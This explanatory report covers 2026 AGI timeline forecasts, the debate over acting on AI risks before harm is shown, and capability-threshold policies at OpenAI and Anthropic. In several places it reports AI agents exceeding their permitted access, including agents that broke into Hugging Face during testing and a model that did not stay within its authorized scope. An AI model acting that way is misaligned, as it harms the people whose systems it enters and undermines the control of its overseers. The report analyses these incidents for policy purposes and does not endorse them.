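The group's model originally used time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved in April from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, without any change in the measured trend.

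By August the group considered this method seriously flawed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they track how fast uplift minus 1 doubles. A rise from 1.5 to 2 is one doubling, and a rise from 2 to 3 is another.

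METR's report on Anthropic implies that AI alone has raised the company's pace to about 1.7 times what it was. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast in August put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

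The forecast date depends on the method. Extending the recent rate of progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's ratings of how much research it has automated gives late 2027. The full model has a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate.

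The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, or if METR overestimated AI's share, several of the methods would be wrong at once. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks the forecasters were right to shorten their timelines but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks they should have shortened them earlier, since the companies had been describing a similar pace for months.

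### Different dates for different events

Other well-known forecasts are much later, partly because they are about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the experts' median would be later, because it would include the 20% chance that this does not happen by 2100.

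AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but did not reach 50% for machines that could fully take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that much of the gap came from the wording of the questions. The survey also predates nearly all the evidence about reasoning models and agents.

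Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, defines general AI with lists of tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a form of the Turing test, do well on a language test and on school mathematics, and explore the first level of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In July 2026 the community's median forecast was August 2028. The harder question adds a two-hour adversarial Turing test and the assembly of a complicated model car, and its median was October 2032. Some of the four-year difference may reflect expectations about robots, since only the harder question includes a physical task.

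| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four set tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
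| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |

The forecasts in the first and fifth rows could both be right, in which case the forecasters would disagree about very little. An AI system might take over AI research in 2027 and still lack, for decades, the data or practical knowledge to replace a strong professional in every office job.

But different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding a standard as the institute's AGI, and the project gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The main disagreement is about how quickly automated AI research would lead to general ability. The institute's panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, so its next survey will show whether that evidence changed forecasts outside the AI Futures Project's circle.

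### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, included enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they raised the figure to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

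Such averages depend on the weighting. Counting every numerical prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category first, raises the February result to a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The items also varied widely, and the effect of AI on the speed of research was one of the furthest behind, at about a sixth of what the scenario had described. Nine months later, METR's report led the same group to conclude that this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the effect grew extremely quickly during 2026 or at least one of the two estimates was very inaccurate. The scenario also described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts at the time, so progress falling behind the scenario doesn't mean that those forecasts were equally wrong.

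Expert panels have instead tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

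Simple extrapolation has also underestimated progress. METR's first estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was about 50 minutes. Doubling that every seven months gives 2.7 hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) is a useful example of a forecaster recording his mistakes. Early in 2025, Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by August. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours, and he pushed his timelines back. In Redwood Research's copy of the post, he writes that 80% success on one-month tasks by the start of 2028 "seems unlikely", although the benchmark trend would reach that target almost exactly then if the current doubling time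 held. He later found that he had underestimated models on easily verified programming tasks. He had expected horizons on these tasks to be about four times METR's figure, but found they were about 20 times that figure.

On Metaculus, the median forecast for the harder question moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 by July 2026, even though benchmark scores rose quickly in between. The forecasters may have decided that the scores were a weaker guide to the remaining tests than they had thought, or the group of forecasters may have changed. Nobody yet knows whether the later date is more accurate, because the event has not happened.

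### What a record on benchmarks is worth

Predictions about benchmarks can be checked within months, so forecasters can learn from them. The results so far support using recent trends to predict next year's scores, with a wide margin of error in both directions. They don't show who is right about AGI, because no forecaster has had the chance to build a track record on that question. A panel that predicted slower progress in mathematics than occurred could still be right about office work, if its error came from underestimating how much training would help on tasks with easily checked answers.

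Success on one kind of forecasting question doesn't guarantee success on another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts the blog consulted thought the newer forecasters were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, which are often the ones that matter for policy.

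A forecast about real work also has to assume that test results carry over to that work. In 2025 METR's time-horizon study concluded that, if its results generalised to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that many readers ignored this condition and took the conclusion as a prediction of AGI. On METR's 16-point scale of messiness, the study's longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Other abilities may also improve at different rates, just as wind turbine prices have fallen more slowly than solar panel prices.

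80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it are still odd experiments, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Forecasters could build a more relevant track record by predicting the results of such experiments, or the share of four- to eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents will complete alone six months from now. If forecasters who predict benchmark scores well also predicted these outcomes well, their dates for larger changes would deserve more weight.

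## When a trend justifies acting before harm is shown

Forecasters disagree by decades about when much more capable AI will arrive, and there is even less evidence about what damage it would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting evidence dilemma, in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, except that AI may leave much less time between the first signs of a problem and the point where control becomes difficult.

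In 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. A later randomized laboratory trial found no clear effect on beginners' success, but it was too small to rule out a doubling. A company that waited for the trial before adding safeguards would have gone months without them and still not had an answer.

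### Limits that no longer hold

Until about ten years ago, it was easy to name simple things that people could do and AI could not. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) gives several examples. In 2010 the best program in an image-recognition contest mislabelled 28.2% of the pictures, while the better of two human annotators mislabelled 5.1%. AI did better than that annotator in 2015. Programs in a 2016 contest had to work out what a pronoun referred to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy won't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The best entrants barely beat chance. By 2022 a language model scored 96.1% on a harder version of the test, on which people scored 94%.

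Karnofsky argues that policymakers can no longer dismiss a risk by pointing to something AI can't do, because for almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that AI will soon do it too. Many possible risks that can't be observed today might therefore matter soon. If governments wait until researchers understand such a risk rigorously, it may already be too high. Karnofsky admits that regulating risks that don't exist yet is inherently hard, and he doesn't claim to know how to do it.

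Karnofsky's argument removes a reason for confidence but gives no date or probability. His examples are also tasks whose answers are easy to check, where one would expect AI to improve fastest. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers found none of the results useful, so some limits still hold. But his argument is still supported by the fact that nobody can say how long those limits will last.

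In 2024 Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors responded to similar worries in a *Science* article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They wanted governments to prepare for the largest risks well before they occur, by combining more safety research with rules that adapt as capabilities change.

### Does waiting produce the evidence?

Opponents of early regulation often ask for evidence first. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, he argued that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. In an article published around the same time, seventeen researchers took the more limited position that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

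Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased and that waiting won't correct it. Companies choose what to disclose, and when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report that other developers could learn from. Researchers also neglect harms that are hard to measure. A good safety record is weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes alone are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 28% per flight.

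Casper and his co-authors also compare AI companies to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research in order to delay regulation. This comparison is less convincing, because there was already a great deal of evidence that smoking kills by the time tobacco companies were asking for more proof. There is no comparable body of evidence for the most serious risks from AI. A company may also be right that evidence is missing, even if it has a selfish motive for pointing this out.

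Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models or report serious incidents. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

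The distinction also helps with rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute. Compute is a poor proxy for danger, so these rules will catch some harmless models. A registration rule would make the developers of those models fill in some forms, while a ban on release would deprive the public of useful products. Critics object that registration is the first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and his co-authors answer that heavier rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers to adopt them. That is a little optimistic, since a regulator with a register can extend its powers more easily than one starting from nothing.

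On this reading, the two sides disagree less than the public debate suggests, because the seventeen researchers asked for strong evidence only where a policy would be hard to reverse. Several of the people involved have also worked together, including Casper and Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the seventeen researchers' paper, who both helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

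### The case for restraint

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for restraint. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products with them and adopting those products, which all happen at different speeds. A chart of capabilities tracks only the first of these, and they expect the economic and social effects to take decades.

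AI has raised programmers' activity much more than the number of software releases, which supports the idea that gains in AI ability produce results slowly. However, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and people adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that using a chatbot is far easier than reorganising a hospital around one.

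Slow adoption would give governments time to respond to harms such as job losses, but it doesn't slow down criminals. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Slow adoption also doesn't prevent accidents inside AI companies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage while their developer was still testing them, before any customer could reject them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try out a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, so that a dangerous system fails while little is at stake, but such trials would have come too late to prevent this damage.

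Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to make it a priority to reduce uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The true risk may be zero, and research could help to find out. They see this as the same kind of uncertainty astronomers had about the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that it had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but its course was already set, and more measurements settled the question.

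Measuring more before acting is good advice as long as the answer comes in time. Astronomers could keep measuring the asteroid because its possible impact was seven years away. If a deflection mission had taken seven years to prepare, somebody would have had to start work on it before knowing whether it was needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions can make things worse. They are particularly critical of nonproliferation, which means trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread, and they say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions also concentrate the market, which protects the large firms they are supposed to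 control. If society relies mainly on restrictions for its defence, a single discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat them.

Early rules can also restrict the wrong thing. The US government once treated encryption software as an aid to criminals. It restricted exports, proposed compulsory backdoors, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have weakened everyone's security to make a few criminals easier to catch. Not every historical example supports restraint, though. Kapoor and Narayanan note that Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

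They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it, instead of nonproliferation. When worms began to spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and issued fixes faster. Nobody restricted access to computers, and these defences worked whatever tools the attackers used. For biological weapons, the same approach would include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would also hinder attackers who don't use AI.

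Resilience is hard to achieve because many agencies, companies and local bodies have to act, and somebody has to pay them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has so far done little to build it. That makes resilience harder to compare with nonproliferation, because proposed defences protect nobody until they are put in place. A fair comparison would be between the restrictions governments would actually enforce and the resilience measures they would fund.

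### What a false alarm costs

If a government acts on a warning and nothing happens, people may pay less attention to the next one. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, describes a cycle in which frightening reports about AI agents lead to quick "debunkings" that blame bad programming or poor security. The essay acknowledges that the technology has real risks, but argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and call for less sweeping measures.

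It is hard to say how much a false alarm reduces the credibility of later warnings. If it made governments ten percentage points less likely to act on a later, correct warning, and acting would have averted 30 units of harm, the false alarm would add three units of expected harm. This is a reason to choose measures that don't need a prediction of disaster to justify them. For example, a hospital can improve its computer security without raising a false alarm, even if no AI attack ever comes. A government that bans a model on the grounds that a catastrophe is near will look foolish if later models turn out to be harmless.

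A warning that something could happen within two years, and that preparing for it would take two years, can be correct even if it doesn't happen. Officials who restate this as "it will happen within two years" make it easier for critics to call the preparation a mistake.

### Where the two sides stand now

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and objects to setting aside risks because they are speculative or not immediate. In the project's November forecasts, AI takes over a company's research within about a year, which would leave little time to wait and see whether such risks are real.

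Narayanan's recent statements allow for that possibility. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) defends the idea of AI as normal technology "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September, when Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude leads, Narayanan doubted that they signaled an approaching intelligence explosion. But he also wrote that a fully automated loop, in which AI improves AI with too few points of human oversight, could upset the balance that keeps people in control. He called such a loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than thresholds based on compute or harm.

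This is a large concession to early action, because a rule against closing that loop would come before any harm from it, on the grounds that people might be unable to correct the harm afterwards. The concession also suggests that the remaining dispute is partly about which trends matter. Narayanan expects the share of research tasks done by AI to approach 100% without a sudden change, because people will still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify. The AI Futures Project sees a rise in that share as a sign that the sudden change is coming.

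The two sides also agree on several measures. Narayanan and Kapoor consider transparency helpful whatever AI turns out to be, and they support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers agree, calls for policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence. Casper and his co-authors asked for much the same a year and a half earlier.

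The disagreement over open-weight models is harder to settle. Making powerful models widely available helps defenders and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power if AI is a normal technology, but it makes a disaster more likely if AI may escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, since releasing models widely and restricting them have opposite effects on these risks. They recommend cautiously supporting open models while being ready to change the policy.

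### Starting now or in a year

A simple calculation shows which facts matter to the decision. Suppose that a protective measure takes some time to build and that a government can begin now or a year from now. The dangerous capability could arrive at three different times:

| When the capability arrives | Measure begun now | Measure begun in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before either version is ready | Too late | Too late |
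| After the early version is ready but before the later one | In time | Too late |
| After both are ready | In time | In time |

The early start makes a difference only in the middle row. Let p be the probability of that row, L the loss that would occur before the later version was ready, and r the share of that loss that the measure would avert. Beginning now is worthwhile if

p × L × r > extra cost of beginning now

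With invented figures of 15% for p, 100 units for L and 30% for r, an early start is worth 4.5 units on average. If p is only 5%, it is worth 1.5 units. A government that would have to pay three extra units to start now should do so in the first case and wait in the second.

The probability p is the chance that the capability arrives in the period covered by the middle row, not the chance that it ever arrives, so it depends on how long the measure takes to build. The four projections for month-long tasks, which used two starting points and two doubling times, gave the end of 2027, the summer of 2029 twice, and early 2032. If work could begin in November 2026 and a measure takes two years, the middle row covers the year from November 2028, which includes two of the four dates. If the measure takes one year, the row covers the year from November 2027, which includes only one. Four dates are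 far too few to give a probability, but they show that the same forecast can justify an early start on one measure and not on another.

A forecast that the capability will arrive sooner doesn't always strengthen the case either. Someone who is certain it will arrive in six months has a p of zero for any measure that takes two years. By this rule, that person should spend the money on a faster measure.

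### What the calculation leaves out

That last result leaves out the value of a late measure, which can still reduce harm. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the capability arrives before either version is ready and that it then does ten units of harm a year. A measure that averts 30% of the harm would avert an expected 1.2 more units if it were ready a year sooner. This gain should be added to the benefit of starting early.

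Waiting also has value, because next year's evidence may show that the measure isn't needed. Suppose the measure costs ten units in all, and there is a 40% chance that the new evidence will show it is needed. A government that waits spends the ten units only in that case, so it spends four on average. A government that starts now may have to commit all ten at once. But if the first year costs only one unit and the government can then stop, starting now costs 1 + 0.4 × 9, or 4.6 units, on average.

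| How the ten units are spent | Extra cost of starting now | Smallest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, with no way back | 6 | 20% |
| One in the first year, the rest only if needed | 0.6 | 2% |

With L at 100 and r at 30%, as before, being able to stop reduces the required probability tenfold, even though the two measures cost the same if the government completes them. A weak forecast can therefore be enough to justify a measure that is easy to abandon, but it would be a poor reason for a permanent one.

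The example assumes that a year of waiting will bring useful evidence. Casper and his co-authors point out that it often won't unless somebody requires companies to report what they know. A government that wants to benefit from waiting therefore has to pay for research and reporting in the meantime.

If L is the extinction of humanity, some people would give it an almost unlimited value because it would rule out all future lives. Any measure with the slightest chance of helping would then pass the test. A ban on open-weight models would pass on its supporters' assumptions, and so would a policy of spreading the models as widely as possible on the assumptions of those who favor it. The test can't be used to choose between the two policies because the people involved disagree about whether r is positive or negative.

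Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations altogether. An insurer can base the probability of a car crash on millions of past crashes, but an AI catastrophe has no similar past cases, and estimates of its probability often differ by orders of magnitude. The objection applies most strongly to L and r. Forecasters do have some record of predicting when capabilities will arrive, though their errors are often large. Analysts can also run the calculation backwards to find how likely the capability must be for a measure to be worthwhile. If the threshold is 2%, people who put the probability at 5% and 50% can agree to start. If it is 20%, they can't, but they will know that they disagree about how likely the capability is.

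They also object that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A public programme to protect hospitals and a ban on publishing a model might cost the same, but the ban needs a justification that its opponents could accept.

### Matching the evidence to the measure

The amount of evidence needed to justify acting early depends on the measure's cost, how easily people can reverse it and how long it takes to prepare.

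| Kind of measure | If it proves unnecessary | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and registration | Some wasted paperwork, easy to end | A plausible trend |
| Defences that also work against existing threats | Part of the money still does some good | A reasonable chance that the capability arrives in the coming years |
| A short delay or limited release of one model | Legitimate users wait for a few months | Tests that show the ability in that model, or fail to rule it out |
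| Licensing, or a lasting ban on a class of models | Lost products, less competition, powers that are hard to remove | Strong evidence of serious harm and that the rule would prevent it |

When a measure takes a long time to prepare, weaker evidence can justify the first steps, because waiting for proof may mean the measure isn't ready when it is needed. Adopting the whole measure still requires as much evidence as it otherwise would. For example, a government that might someday need a licensing system can train inspectors and pay for better tests without yet requiring anyone to hold a licence.

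Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a measure needs more evidence if it acts on expected instead of demonstrated harm, burdens people who wouldn't themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. An emergency order banning the release of any powerful model would do all three. They think voluntary testing before release needs relatively little evidence, and that it could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

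Measures can also be harder to reverse than they look. In *Locked Down*, Leicht observes that the US government often partly reverses its hurried decisions about AI, but that something usually remains, and control over information and power becomes more concentrated. An expiry date helps because supporters then have to argue for the measure again with newer evidence. The government also has to decide in advance what it would measure, or the same arguments will return when the date arrives.

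Reversibility matters for releases as well as for restrictions. When a developer can't tell whether a new model is dangerous, a three-month delay has drawbacks, especially if it keeps a useful tool from people who defend computer networks. But the developer can end the delay at any time, whereas nobody can recall the model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

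## Capability triggers in company policies and laws

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if one of its models has a certain dangerous ability, it will put specific safeguards in place before continuing work on the model or releasing it. People who expect that ability next year and people who expect it in twenty years can support the same commitment, because most of the burden comes only once a model has the ability.

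METR developed the idea of capability triggers for AI companies in 2023 with a collaborator who describes that work in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind that September, and OpenAI followed in December. Such a commitment needs a capability threshold (a stated level of ability), a test that can detect the ability, a corresponding safeguard, and someone with the authority to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

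### OpenAI's Critical level for hacking

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

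OpenAI tests for this with automated hacking exercises, which only approximate the threshold. When a model does well, the company brings in experts to examine it more closely. A positive result is easy to confirm, but a negative one is much less certain because the testers may have given the model poor tools or stopped too early.

At the High level, safeguards have to be ready before release. At the Critical level they also have to cover development, because a model this good at hacking can do damage before any customer uses it. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision.

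### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double speed, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

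The new pace must be double the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The choice of baseline matters because METR measured its 1.9-fold acceleration against a period it thinks may have been unusually slow. Measured against a faster period, the same progress would fall further short of a doubling. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

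No single test can establish all this, so Anthropic's staff weigh the evidence in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's planned safeguards include logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans ambitious research into protecting its models from theft.

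The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. ETV Bharat identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who answered METR's findings. The board and a trust that elects some of its directors must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

### What OpenAI held back in 2026

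OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full cyber capabilities.

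In practice, the framework's halt on development became a pause on some work, followed by a restricted release. This is consistent with the 2025 text if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by September, but outsiders must rely mostly on the company's own account to judge whether it had. The restrictions mainly address misuse by customers and do much less about agents that break rules inside the company, which was the problem at Hugging Face.

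| 2026 | What the company held back | What came before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: training that prepares models for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and the warning about Astra |
| September | OpenAI: Astra's advanced hacking functions, for most users | The Critical threshold |
| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Agents that exceeded their permitted access |
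| September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| November | Anthropic: training of its next base model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard that the company set for itself |

OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The account of GPT-6.1 Astra comes from the Wall Street Journal. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) dates the decision to the day before the company's developer conference.

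Only the restriction on Astra's hacking functions clearly followed from a threshold that a company had written down in advance. A capability threshold would not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because its predecessor had already reached the top level. The reported fault was in how the new model tended to behave, which capability tests don't measure. Companies that rely on capability triggers therefore also need rules about behaviour. By 2026, the decisions that most visibly delayed models were about behaviour or security.

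### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Its old policy matched each capability level with the protections needed to keep the risk acceptable, and committed the company to pausing if its protections fell behind (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

On 10 February Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

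The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model past the research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is close to the frontier. Anthropic has since clarified that it may also pause in other cases, but doesn't have to.

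The company defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose influence and the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

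Critics object more to the timing of the change than to the reasoning behind it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Supporters reply that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that early if-then commitments could include an escape clause in case a developer outside the agreement was close to building more capable models. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader accepted this from the person who had written about such clauses, but said Anthropic employees had never described the commitment to him that way.

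The argument from competition is serious, but it applies in almost any situation where the pledge would have mattered, because a company with no close rivals has little reason to break such a promise. People who joined or supported Anthropic because of the pledge understood it as a promise that would hold in hard cases.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic changed the definition of its research threshold twice more after February. The February wording referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant AI progress.

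The July revision addressed a case in which progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, but AI tools restored it to that speed. AI would then have doubled the speed of progress relative to the scenario without it, but the observed speed would be unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a process that keeps speeding up. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

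Each of these clarifications is reasonable on its own, but they came while the company was approaching the threshold, and the July change made the threshold harder to meet. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a threshold has to know which version applied on a given date.

In its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. An outside review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

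In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic held that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. That is only 1.5% below two, and no available method can measure the pace that precisely. METR's own later estimate had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

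METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called an early warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, of METR, thought Anthropic had crossed it by the time of the November findings.

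Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its clearest answers appeared in documents for investors. On 26 October it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and according to Zinner, the company wrote in the amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November the company wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

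A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The company wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, but that it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

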